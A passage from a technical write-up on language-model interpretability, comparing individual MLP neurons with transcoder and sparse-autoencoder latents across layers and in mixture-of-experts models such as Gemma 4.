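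Neurons also become harder to interpret when we look beyond their strongest activations. In another test, a language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and was asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but fell noticeably behind when the excerpts came from the whole range.

A learned direction can help, as in this example from Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "Teddy". A transcoder had a latent whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Its decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions. The similarity was 0.85, compared with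 0.73 for the best single neuron.

Small groups of neurons may therefore be a useful compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations into such groups. The groups scored about as well as SAE latents on interpretability and were better for steering the model. Because they combine neurons, the method relies on the privileged axes without requiring every concept to have its own axis.

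### Late layers and larger layers

The case for neurons is strongest in the later MLP layers. In circuits built from transcoder latents, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the units in the last third of nearly every model Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, but at most 33% in the first third. The early share fell further when they kept only the most influential units. They suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic. Neurons also failed to identify the two-word phrases in early layers.

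These results do not show that single coordinates are good units elsewhere in a transformer. In the agreement experiments, neurons gave smaller circuits than the coordinates of the residual stream or the attention outputs. Many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, work on the residual stream, so we can't tell from a comparison with MLP neurons whether the stream's own coordinates could replace them.

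Most of the models in these studies were also dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, so they can have far more neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 90,000 neurons in the experts of each layer, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. The best single neurons in the Gemma 4 model matched 20.1% of the two-word phrases. The models differ in other ways, but this is early evidence that some concepts lack their own neuron simply because the layer is too small.
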